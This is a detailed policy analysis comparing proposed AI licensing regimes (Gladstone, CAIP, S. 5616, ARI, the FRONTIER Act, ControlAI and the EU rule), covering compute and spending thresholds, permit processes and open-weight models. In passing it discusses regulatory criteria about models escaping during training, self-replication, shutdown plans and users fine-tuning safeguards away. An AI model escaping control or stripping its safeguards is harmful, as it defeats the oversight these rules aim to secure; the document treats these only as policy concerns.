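Tier 4 attracted most of the attention. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year before the plan, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the Tier 4 line. Google's Gemini Ultra was also over the line. But TIME reported in March 2024 that the ban in the example would start just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. Both accounts can be right only if GPT-4 used less than half the compute that outsiders estimated.

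Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI bills at length, liked the structure but objected to the numbers. He saw no reason to treat a leak of GPT-3.5, a Tier 3 model, as serious. He opposed a ban that covered GPT-4 because it would either leave the existing models with a permanent monopoly or force their owners to withdraw them. He thought the rules as written would gravely harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than China. He suggested thresholds of 10²⁴ for Tier 2 and at least 10²⁵ for Tier 3, more likely 10²⁶ in practice. The lowest threshold he could imagine for an outright ban was 10²⁷, a hundred times the figure in the example.

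Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied that the numbers were examples of how to calculate a consistent set of licensing thresholds from the plan's principles, not recommendations. Any concrete figure, he wrote, would have been out of date within months. He added that the plan had labeled the numbers as examples in several places, and that his correction also applied to most of the commentary by Ben Brooks, who had gone through the full document too. Mowshowitz conceded the point but answered that the warning should appear wherever a reader might see the numbers alone. He also thought authors should choose example figures they would be willing to see adopted.

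Harris is right that Gladstone's plan does not propose a ban at 10²⁵, and critics who say it does misreport it. But the example is still evidence about the method. If careful use of the method in early 2024 put the leading commercial models in the forbidden tier, then either the assumptions were too pessimistic or the plan's principles imply a restriction that drastic. A legislator would want to know which is true before giving an agency the power to apply the method.

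### The breakout timeline

The example is based on the "breakout timeline", which Harris and colleagues define as the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current state of the art, under assumptions vetted by experts. Nuclear inspectors also use "breakout" for the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The example regime aims for a timeline of 18 months to train a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions. The regulator would set the tiers to give the contingency planners the warning they need.

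A simplified calculation, which is not Gladstone's own, shows how time and hardware are related:

- Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds.
- Finishing in that time takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.7 × 10⁷, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the job takes about 1,100 chips.

An actor with 1,100 such chips would need about 18 months, while the 100,000-chip data center in the first section's example would need about six days. The target is therefore achievable only if the actors that worry the government can't get more than about a thousand good chips, so it has consequences for export controls as well as licensing.

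It also has consequences for publishing models. Suppose that the same actor downloads a published model and continues training it, and that all the compute spent on that model counts toward the goal. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations saves the actor less than 5 percent of the work. One trained with 10²⁵ saves almost half, which cuts the timeline from 18 months to a little over nine. This is a reason to start restricting publication somewhere between those two figures, although compute from separate training runs doesn't simply add up in practice. An actor who steals the finished model needs no training time, so the method only works if the weights are secure.

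Better training methods also shorten the timeline. If somebody publishes a technique that halves the compute needed for a GPT-4 equivalent, 1,100 chips can train one in nine months. To get back to 18 months, the government would have to limit the actor to about 550 chips, and it can't recall chips the actor already has.

An 18-month target now looks out of reach if it is measured against the current state of the art. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, puts the performance gap between open models and the leading closed ones at four to eight months. This gap differs from a breakout timeline because the groups that publish open models may have more chips than the actors Gladstone had in mind, and may learn from the closed models. But those actors can download the open models. A drafter who borrows the method would have to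 choose a shorter target, or apply the method to particular dangerous capabilities that developers haven't yet published.

### CAIP's move from compute to money

CAIP's 2024 bill, which Mowshowitz reviews clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024), also has four tiers, but compute alone determines only the lowest. A system is low-concern (Tier 1) if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and medium-concern if it used at least that much but doesn't meet the criteria for a higher tier. High-concern systems have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier of AI development.

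The bill combines these definitions with a test. The developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan and then test the system every month. If the system reached 80 percent on any benchmark listed in the bill, it would become high-concern and need permits, so the developer would have to report the result and stop training. The bill also has a higher tier for very high-concern systems, but gives no numerical threshold for it.

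This design avoids Gladstone's problem with GPT-4, because size alone doesn't make a model forbidden. But it relies heavily on the benchmarks. If a monthly test came back at 81 percent after a company had spent $50 million on a run, the company would have to leave its chips idle or use them for something else while it applied for a permit. It would therefore be tempted to apply early or to test badly. The design also exempts small models from monthly testing. A distilled model that took 5 × 10²³ operations starts out as low-concern, however well it would score on the tests.

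Mowshowitz thought 10²⁴ was too low here as well. The phrase "final training run" also needs a clearer definition, since a developer might split its training into stages and argue that only the last one counts.

The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill replaces most of this with a single threshold, under which developers that spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt. To compare the two bills, suppose a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second costs $2 an hour to rent. A billion dollars then buys about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 700 times the 2024 bill's threshold for monthly testing. The comparison is rough because a developer can spend $1 billion across many smaller runs, most of which may produce nothing dangerous.

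The new spending threshold exempts nearly every start-up and university, which makes the bill easier to defend in Congress, but it gives up on covering dangerous models regardless of who makes them. Commenting on another proposal in April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-based ones because compute thresholds were clearer and easier to verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor developer-based thresholds. The choice partly depends on where a drafter expects the danger to appear. A spending threshold will easily cover the relevant companies if only the richest can reach a dangerous capability in the next few years, but it will cover only the original developer if others can copy the capability cheaply within months.

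### The 10²⁶ line

Congress has mostly settled on 10²⁶ operations. The figure goes back at least to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it for reporting requirements. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that its thresholds were meant to be temporary. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a comparatively small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

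The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the Romney bill, sets three conditions for covering a model. The model must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, be accessible to users in the United States, and be either broadly capable or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber capabilities. The Biden order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but under the bill even a specialist biology model must pass 10²⁶. The access condition could also exclude models still in training. The bill counts a company as a developer once it starts a training run, but a half-trained model may not be accessible to any users.

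ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes rules for developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI says only the largest training runs use that much compute, and it intends to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers. Coverage doesn't depend on who has access to a model, so the rules would apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

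The one-year window could let a company drop out of regulation too early. Suppose a company finishes a very large model in January 2027 and spends 13 months selling it, with little new training. In February 2028 the company no longer meets the spending test, although millions of people may be using the model. A drafter can fix this by covering a developer for as long as anyone uses a model that met the test.

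The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold, then classifies companies by revenue and AI development spending. A frontier developer is any company that has trained or begun to train a model above 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has also had gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill counts affiliates together, which stops a group from splitting its accounts to stay below the thresholds. Large and very large developers must publish a safety framework, but the private assessments apply only to very large ones.

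Companies must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A well-funded laboratory with revenue below $50 million could therefore spend $15 billion on frontier models and still be a plain frontier developer. The revenue test may be meant to protect young companies, but revenue has no obvious connection with danger, and Dean Ball's draft statute uses the same $1 billion spending test without a revenue test. The House bill also counts spending on security and evaluation toward its thresholds, so a company near the line could reach the next tier by spending more on safety.

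State and foreign laws set different thresholds. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law covers models that exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute cost, as well as models distilled from them. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can argue that their model does not pose that risk, and the European Commission can add a model below that threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

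Some campaigners would set the threshold far lower. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, the training article of a draft treaty, would allow training runs above 10²⁴ only as specific exceptions granted by an international body. Its next band begins at 10²², a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the House bill. Thresholds that low make sense if the purpose is to stop AI from advancing, but a licensing agency that used them would have to regulate a great many models that nobody considers dangerous today.

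### Four models under each scheme

The rules can be compared by applying the formula to specific model sizes. Suppose a developer trains three conventional models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each. The smallest takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the other two take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁵. Suppose also that a fourth model takes 3 × 10²⁶, and that all four are general-purpose and available to American users.

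| Rule | 8 billion parameters (7.2 × 10²³) | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10²⁴) | 405 billion parameters (3.6 × 10²⁵) | Fourth model (3 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's example | Tier 2, or Tier 3 at 70% on MMLU | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |
| CAIP 2024 | Tier 1 | Tier 2, or Tier 3 at 80% on a listed benchmark | Tier 2, or Tier 3 at 80% on a listed benchmark | Tier 3 if near the frontier or at 80% on a listed benchmark |
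| CAIP 2025 | Exempt if the developer spends under $1 billion on training | Same | Same | Same |
| S. 5616 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| ARI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the developer spent $100 million on training in the past year |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with duties set by the developer's revenue and spending |
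| EU AI Act | Below the line | Below the line | Above the line | Above the line |

At $2 per chip-hour, the four runs would cost about $1 million, $9 million, $51 million and $417 million. So even the largest would not bring its developer under CAIP's 2025 bill unless the company also spent heavily on other training. It would easily meet ARI's spending test if the developer had spent the money within the past year.

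Under the FRONTIER Act, the requirements for the fourth model would depend as much on its developer as on the model itself, so three companies that trained identical models could face different rules. A start-up with $2 billion of AI spending and $40 million of revenue over 36 months would not have to publish a safety framework, while one with the same spending and $300 million of revenue would. A company with $20 billion of revenue and $15 billion of AI spending would need both a published framework and a private assessment.

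A rich developer with an efficient training method could avoid all the rules set at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on research, finds a much better way to train, and builds the most capable model in the world with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. ARI's rule, S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. The CAIP bill of 2024 would cover it as a frontier system, and the 2025 bill would cover its developer if at least $1 billion of the money had gone on training. The gap exists because the federal proposals join their conditions with "and", so each extra condition narrows the rule and gives companies another way to avoid it. A law that applied to models that passed 10²⁶ operations or whose developer spent $1 billion would cover this company, but also some rich companies with harmless models.

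### What better training methods do to the lines

Cases like this become more likely as training methods improve. In 2026 Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, described a test of a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. The model trained with the new optimizer, Aurora, scored 10 points higher on MMLU than one trained with Muon, an earlier method. By the formula, each run takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 150,000 times less than the 10²⁶ threshold, and the gain may not hold at full scale. But a change of optimizer can move a model across a pass mark like Gladstone's 70 percent without changing the compute the formula gives.

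Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite a larger reduction. Google DeepMind's Griffin model performed about as well as comparable standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. If a developer could achieve the same reduction with the fourth model in the table, its training would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁶, which is below every federal compute threshold.

Small efficiency gains add up. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, the fourth model's abilities would take 10²⁶ operations after one year and 3.3 × 10²⁵ after two. New models with the same abilities would start to fall outside the law within about a year. If the compute fell to a third every two years instead, this would take about two years. A bill that takes a year to pass and another year to produce rules could lose much of its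 coverage before the agency opens.

Training after the main run, if the law counts it, can instead push a model over the threshold. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. They then improve it with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. If the main run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the later stages take 4 × 10²⁵, only the total exceeds 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, and the EU rule is also cumulative. CAIP's "final training run" could be read to exclude some of this training.

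Counting the later stages of training makes it unclear who the developer is. If a small company spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the resulting model is still above the threshold. On one reading of the FRONTIER Act, the small company has trained a frontier model. It would avoid the heavier duties because it isn't large, but a drafter should still specify who counts as a developer, for example by including a company that modifies a model only if it adds a minimum amount of compute.

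None of the compute thresholds include the computation a model uses when people run it. If better tools or longer reasoning bring out a dangerous capability after release, there is no new training to report, and only continued testing would detect it.

### Who can move a threshold

In its April 2025 comments, the Institute for Law & AI called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without updates a law will soon stop covering what its drafters intended. The blueprints differ on who should update the threshold and whether it can be raised, lowered or both.

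A single compute threshold can't work for long as a way both to pick out the few leading models and to catch every model that could help someone make a pathogen. A threshold meant to pick out the leaders should rise, because they use more compute over time and the companies trailing them eventually cross any fixed number. But it should fall if it is meant to catch every model that could help make a pathogen, since better methods let smaller training runs produce that ability.

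The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, but the same section only allows increases. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If officials found in 2028 that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could cause a catastrophe, they could not lower the threshold to cover them. Congress would have to amend the act, and states couldn't cover those models in the meantime because the July bill would block their own frontier safety rules.

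CAIP's 2024 model bill would require the administrator to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz objected that the administrator should also check whether each threshold was still necessary, so that the agency would drop rules that no longer made sense. The bill gives the administrator broad power to modify the technical thresholds by rulemaking, so the agency could relax them, but the annual review only requires it to look for inadequate ones.

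Under S. 5616, the Commerce Department could not change the threshold itself. It would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that models' capabilities could pose. This keeps a major decision with elected legislators, but the threshold would stay the same whenever Congress was too busy or divided to act. Gladstone would let the regulator set the numbers.

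ARI gives its regulator the most flexible instructions. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute became a worse guide to capability. Eventually, with technical help from CAISI, it would replace the threshold with a workable definition based on capabilities. The blueprint sets no date for that change. This is sensible given the state of capability tests, but a regulator that found the work difficult could put it off indefinitely.

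Companies can fairly object to a threshold that officials can lower at will, since a start-up might plan a model for a year and then find that the rules had changed. A statute could let officials raise or lower the threshold but exempt developers whose spending is below a floor that only Congress can change, such as ARI's $100 million a year on training. This would protect small developers from an overeager agency. It would also exempt a company that built a dangerous model for $20 million, unless the statute let officials add models based on their capabilities, as the European Commission can.

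## Designing the permit process

Once a law covers a model, the drafter still has to decide which steps need permission, what the developer must show, and how long the agency may take to answer. CAIP's 2024 bill addresses all three in unusual detail. The clause numbers below come from Mowshowitz's commentary, so readers should check them against CAIP's text before citing them.

### Registration and monthly tests

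Suppose a start-up plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run will take about 145 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $7 million. A model trained with that much compute is medium-concern if it has no known dangerous capability.

Under section 7, the start-up must register its plan before training. It must state who is training the model, what the model is for, the most compute it will use, and where the training will happen, including any cloud services. It must also give the model's final benchmark scores, which it can't know yet. Mowshowitz found this requirement weird. Predicted scores would make more sense, and the agency could later compare them with the actual scores to learn which developers forecast well.

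Suppose the model scores 82 percent on a listed benchmark in its fourth monthly test, just above the 80 percent limit. The start-up has to stop training and apply for permits. If the agency takes 60 days to answer, the idle chips cost about $2.9 million, more than 40 percent of the original training budget.

Monthly tests only work for slow training runs. A company with 100,000 of the same chips could finish this run in about 35 hours, before the first test was due. The bill could treat both companies alike by requiring a test after each tenth of the planned compute.

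### Four permits for one model

Section 8 requires separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment. A grandfather clause covers existing systems.

The hardware permit covers a specific collection of chips, and the holder must apply again before substantially changing or adding to that collection. The agency scores the applicant's cybersecurity, protection against physical theft and checks on customers (clause 8g). These factors suit a cloud company better than a start-up that rents chips from one, so the statute should specify which of the two has to apply.

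The training permit applies to one system with the features described in the application. Clause 8i has the longest list of scoring factors:

- the highest capabilities the developer intends the model to have, and why they would be safe
- a theory that predicts how the model's capabilities will develop
- what the developer will do if the predictions fail, including a full halt and a report to the government
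- a compute limit and a schedule
- protection against the model escaping during training
- who in the company and the government will receive which information, and when
- how the developer will detect attempts at unauthorized access

The start-up is badly placed to satisfy this list. If it did not expect the 82 percent, it is applying for a training permit just after its own forecast failed.

A weights permit lets the holder possess one particular set of weights. The agency considers how dangerous the weights are and whether the applicant knows its customers' real identities, can prevent theft, and limits access to people with the proper permits (8h). Mowshowitz thought the customer checks belonged with deployment.

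The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users. Clause 8j requires evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. The developer also needs plans to trace the system's use, keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws, stop later modifications from making it more dangerous, and monitor it and shut it down if necessary. The agency then weighs the danger that the system could speed up AI development, survive and spread on its own, or help with catastrophes such as biological attacks. Mowshowitz objected to the rule on countries, arguing that a developer with adequate precautions should be able to serve users anywhere.

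The start-up could apply for the hardware, training and weights permits together, so the four 60-day reviews wouldn't have to run one after another and take 240 days. It can't get a deployment permit until it has a final version, so it would wait at least twice, for up to 120 days in total. A drafter could shorten the second wait by letting developers file a draft deployment application during training and add the final test results later.

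### The short form

Makers of some narrow systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages (8d). The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz grew less confident toward the end of the list because an image generator can do frightening things. He thinks eligibility for the form should depend mostly on a system's underlying capabilities rather than its declared use.

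Jules Robins, a reader whose assessment Mowshowitz published, noticed a similar gap. A model built for a narrow task may need broad abilities to do it well. Economic forecasting, for instance, is on the fast-track list, but a model might have to forecast much of what happens in the world to predict supply and demand.

A company that lightly fine-tunes an approved general-purpose model to recommend films probably shouldn't have to file a long application. A shorter form could be limited to models that have a narrow purpose and score low on standard tests for dangerous capabilities. This would admit the film recommender but exclude a very capable forecasting model.

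The bill also provides for application fees, without amounts, and exempts research, fast-track and open-source applicants.

### Scores instead of fixed requirements

The bill leaves most of the approval criteria to the agency, which would write rules on how to score each application and what it takes to pass (8e). The agency could require outside audits, limits on compute use, watermarks, insurance, and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into the developer's systems. If it chose not to require one of the listed precautions, it would have to explain why. It would update the criteria at least once a year.

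The factors that apply to every permit (8f) include a plan to insure against or otherwise reduce the risks, a plan to detect and report incidents, and a demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities. The agency would also consider the applicant's resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans.

The argument for this flexibility is that nobody knew in 2024 what the right requirements would be, and Congress would be slow to fix any it got wrong. Mowshowitz praised the choice of factors but disliked the scoring, because a company could gather expensive resources, do as well as it could on every factor, and still not know whether it would pass. He wanted many of the factors to become clear, fixed requirements.

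Adding up points also lets an applicant make up for a serious weakness with high scores elsewhere. If protection against theft is worth 10 points out of 100 and the pass mark is 70, an applicant with no such protection could still pass with a score of 90. The statute could prevent this by requiring a minimum score on each essential safeguard.

### Judges, deadlines and appeals

A panel of three "AI Judges", chosen at random, decides each application with help from private technical evaluators (section 10). Despite the name, the judges are human, and Mowshowitz suggested calling them something else. The panel can approve an application, reject it, attach conditions or request revisions.

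The panel has 60 days, but the bill allows for the agency lacking the capacity to meet that deadline. If the panel is late, the developer has to keep waiting.

Random selection makes it harder for an official to send an application to a friendly or hostile judge. It also makes borderline decisions depend on luck, and Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions. Suppose 70 percent of the judges consider a model too dangerous to approve, and the other 30 percent would approve it. If judges vote independently, a three-judge panel deciding by majority has about a 22 percent chance of approving the model. If the developer can resubmit to a new panel each time, its chance of getting a permit rises to 39 percent after two attempts and 52 percent after three. Sending resubmissions back to the original panel would largely solve this problem.

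A rejected applicant can appeal to a fixed board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts (section 11). Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because the worst error is to punish an innocent person, whereas in AI licensing the worst error is to approve a dangerous model. He would have set less stringent requirements but given companies only one attempt.

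The bill has some protection against lax approvals. Robins welcomed its rules that deny a permit when there is disagreement, and a second official's legal standing to challenge an agency head who isn't cautious enough. But one appeal is also worth keeping for applicants, since a panel can misread a technical filing and a wrongful refusal could ruin a small company.

### Extremely high-concern systems

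Section 9 creates a separate standard for "extremely high-concern" systems without defining them. The agency would have 12 months after the bill's passage to write the definition and 30 months to write the deployment requirements, so for up to 18 months it could classify a system as extremely high-concern before it had any rules for approving one. The bill should specify whether such a system has to wait for those rules or can use the ordinary process.

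The agency would have to consider whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe and whether there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned. It would also have to consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate on its own, or to accelerate science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

Mowshowitz answered no to all of these, though he allowed that a new architecture or a proof might someday change the first two answers. A system inherently unable to do the dangerous things would probably not belong in the category. The standard is therefore close to a ban, much like Gladstone's Tier 4. Mowshowitz supported having such a ceiling but objected that the bill leaves the agency to set it later, possibly far too high or too low.

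### How the other proposals handle permission

Gladstone's proposed agency would license training and deployment, and forbid training above a higher threshold. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the agency could raise that threshold once there was enough evidence that the most advanced systems were safe, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

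The conditions become stricter with each tier, from the MMLU test in Tier 2 to guarded weights in Tier 3 and the ban in Tier 4. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, considered the requirements for Tiers 2 and 3 mostly reasonable if the thresholds were right. He was less happy with the plan's controls on publishing research into AI capabilities, which mention techniques such as FlashAttention, which makes language models run more efficiently. TIME reports that the plan concedes that blocking efficiency research might hurt the American AI industry and be unworkable.

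ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licenses. A training license would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system. A compute license would apply to cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10¹⁷ operations per second. An application license would cover products built on a licensed model, and the developer would have to declare each product's purpose and sector.

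The compute threshold for licensing data centers is low. A data center running at exactly that threshold, 10¹⁷ operations per second, would need more than three years to reach the threshold for a training license. ControlAI wants to stop people from using large amounts of computing power for unregulated development, and a low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among several sites. But the regulator would also have to license many data centers that never train a frontier model.

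The application license would affect even more companies. Under ControlAI's proposal, the regulator would automatically approve an application if it was substantially similar to an existing license and didn't significantly upgrade the model's capabilities. If 50,000 businesses built products on licensed models and 98 percent qualified for automatic approval, the regulator would still have 1,000 applications to decide. ControlAI argues that without these licenses, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model, seek approval for one narrow use, and evade the rules for other sectors.

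ControlAI would also prohibit certain capabilities, even in models too small to need a license: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping a designated environment, and improving other AI systems. To build or deploy any system, developers would need a robust safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system will remain predictable and controllable. The regulator could forbid a system from using outside networks even if the system was authorized to access them.

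These prohibitions need much more precise wording. Read literally, the rule against AI improving other AI could ban a coding assistant that fixes a bug in training code. This breadth fits ControlAI's aim of preventing superintelligence, but developers could not tell from the brief which ordinary engineering tools they may use.

Under S. 5616, the Romney bill, a developer would submit a written notice instead of applying for a permit. The developer would test its own model with an evaluation designed by the Commerce Department and send the results with the notice. A new Under Secretary could then start a review but wouldn't have to. The evaluation would cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would compare the model with what a person could do without access to any frontier model covered by the bill.

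The Under Secretary would have 90 days from accepting the notice to complete a review, and five more to announce the result. If the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit its deployment and would have to explain why. The developer could then request a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. If it used both and every official took the full time, the process would last 280 days.

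S. 5616 has two significant gaps. It bars deployment only after the Under Secretary has issued a prohibition, so a developer could send its notice and release the model the next day. The Secretary may set timelines by regulation, which could include a waiting period, but the bill doesn't require one. The bill's access condition could also exclude from review a model that is waiting for its first release, although courts would probably avoid a reading that made the review pointless.

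| Proposal | What needs permission | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | If the agency is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP 2024 | Hardware, training, weights and deployment of high-concern systems | Three judges, then an appeals board and the courts | Score on the listed factors | 60 days | The developer waits |
| Gladstone | Training and deployment above a threshold | FAISA | RADA safeguards | None in the plan's summary | The developer waits |
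| ControlAI | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, large computing sites, and applications of licensed models | The new regulator | Adequate safety plans and no prohibited capability | None in the brief | The developer waits, unless approval is automatic |
| S. 5616 | Nothing, but Commerce can prohibit deployment | The Under Secretary, then the Secretary | Sufficient mitigation of five types of risk | 90 days | The developer can deploy unless regulations impose a wait |

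The consequence of a late answer, shown in the last column, matters more than the length of the deadlines. Under the first three proposals, a late answer costs the developer money, while under S. 5616 it exposes the public to a model the government has not finished checking. A statute could divide the risk between developers and the public by extending the deadline once, for a fixed period, if the agency explained in writing what it still needed to test.

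### A good safety plan and a poor reputation

Suppose CAIP's agency gives up to 80 points for an applicant's safety plan and up to 20 for its resources and reputation, with a pass mark of 75. A newcomer gets 68 for its plan and 4 for its resources and reputation, for a total of 72, and fails. An established company with a weaker plan gets 60 and 18, and passes with 78. The newcomer might meet every specific safety requirement and still be unable to operate.

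Mowshowitz thought the factor was plainly meant to give the government discretion. He argued that officials could use it to lock out newcomers or punish a developer that had annoyed them, and gave Elon Musk as an example of someone who might be refused a permit.

Events in 2026 make this objection more serious. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the Pentagon's preferred contract terms. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration then applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration to punish companies that politicians dislike. A reputation score would make such punishment easier to defend, since officials could present it as part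 of the ordinary permit process.

Mowshowitz himself acknowledges the case for letting officials consider whether an applicant is likely to keep its safety plan, since the plan is only a promise. If they can't, the rules have to be strict enough to control a company that looks for every loophole, and careful companies have to follow those stricter rules too. Robins likewise thought the bill would work only if senior officials embraced its purpose.

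A drafter can keep most of the benefit of considering a company's reputation by counting only recorded conduct, such as false filings or broken permit conditions. A company with a bad record might have to accept more frequent inspections, and the agency could refuse a permit only if it explained why no condition would be enough. A newcomer would start with a clean record rather than a low score. Fortune's writer sympathized with Anthropic's request for a statutory process, and much of the value of such a process would come from narrow, published criteria.

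### A model whose weights will be public

Mowshowitz counts eight considerations for deployment in clause 8j and thinks an open-weight model fails five of them. The developer can't trace everyone who uses a downloaded copy, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent modifications, or shut it down. It also can't show that the model will stay aligned, since users can train the safeguards away. If all eight considerations counted equally and the model fully satisfied the other three, it would score 37.5 percent.

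The weights permit creates another obstacle because the agency would score how well the applicant limits access to people with the proper permits, and anyone can download published weights.

Clause 8k of CAIP's bill would forbid an automatic decision against open-source systems and require the agency to weigh their risks fairly against the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". Mowshowitz, who supports restrictions on the most capable open models, considered this an evasion. In his view, a high-concern model with public weights can't satisfy any reasonable version of the rubrics, so the bill should ban it explicitly.

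Gladstone's plan is more direct about open weights. TIME reports that it urges the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. Edouard Harris told the magazine that open source was generally wonderful and that his team had looked for alternatives for a long time. The low cost of removing a model's safeguards once users have its weights swayed the team. ControlAI's brief doesn't mention open weights, but it requires shutdown procedures that a developer could not carry out on other people's copies.

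Critics doubt that an American ban would work and worry about its drawbacks. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked in TIME whether the open-source community would move to Europe. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* finds preliminary evidence that open models could help the Defense Department with cybersecurity and innovation and give it a wider choice of suppliers.

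S. 5616 treats open models more evenly. Releasing one counts as deployment, but the bill doesn't require the developer to be able to trace or recall it. The developer must have done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. A model that adds little to anyone's ability to build a weapon could meet that standard with its weights public.

The comparison in S. 5616 leaves out other covered models. If a model with the same dangerous abilities is already free to download, publishing a second one may add little risk, but the bill would compare it with a world in which nobody has access to the first. In his review of the Gladstone plan, Mowshowitz accepted that the existence of a clearly stronger open model is evidence that releasing a weaker one is safe.

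A better rubric for public weights would test the model with its safeguards removed. Testers would fine-tune it to answer harmful requests, give it good tools, and measure how much more it helped than what was already available. If it added no serious danger, the developer wouldn't need to trace users or shut down copies. If it did, the agency would refuse permission to publish the weights, though it could still allow the developer to host the model. This rule would still ban some open models, but only if tests showed a serious danger. Because tests can miss abilities that people discover later, a cautious agency might require a period of hosted use before publication.

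### A small change to a permitted model

Under CAIP's bill, a developer needs a new deployment permit if it substantially changes the model or its users. It needs a new training permit to add features that were not in the original application (8b). Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini model what might count as a new feature. Gemini's speculative answer was that even a button to clear the chat history could count, but an improvement in the model's speed or efficiency probably wouldn't, though that could matter far more for safety. Gemini's reading has no legal authority, but the bill's wording clearly allows some odd results.

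A developer that improves its model every month would file 12 deployment applications a year if each change counted as substantial. With a 60-day review, it would usually have two applications pending. If it had to wait for one decision before filing the next, it could release only about six updates a year. Large companies could employ permanent staff to prepare the filings, while a start-up would have to take engineers away from other work. Review would also delay updates that make a model safer. If users discover a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon, waiting 60 days to release the correction would be worse than releasing it without review.

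Developers have to file repeatedly because a permit for one system shouldn't cover a very different one. Mowshowitz accepted this principle and thought the rule could work if the agency approved trivial changes quickly and examined the risky ones properly, but he doubted the agency would reliably do both. CAIP's fast track might help with small fine-tuning jobs. ControlAI's automatic approval for similar applications is simpler, though someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

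The statute could instead define a substantial change by what it does to the model. For example, a developer might need a new review if it added more than 10 percent to the training compute, if the model scored significantly higher on a dangerous-capability test, or if the model gained a powerful new tool such as unrestricted internet access. Other changes would require only a notice, and urgent safety fixes could take effect immediately.

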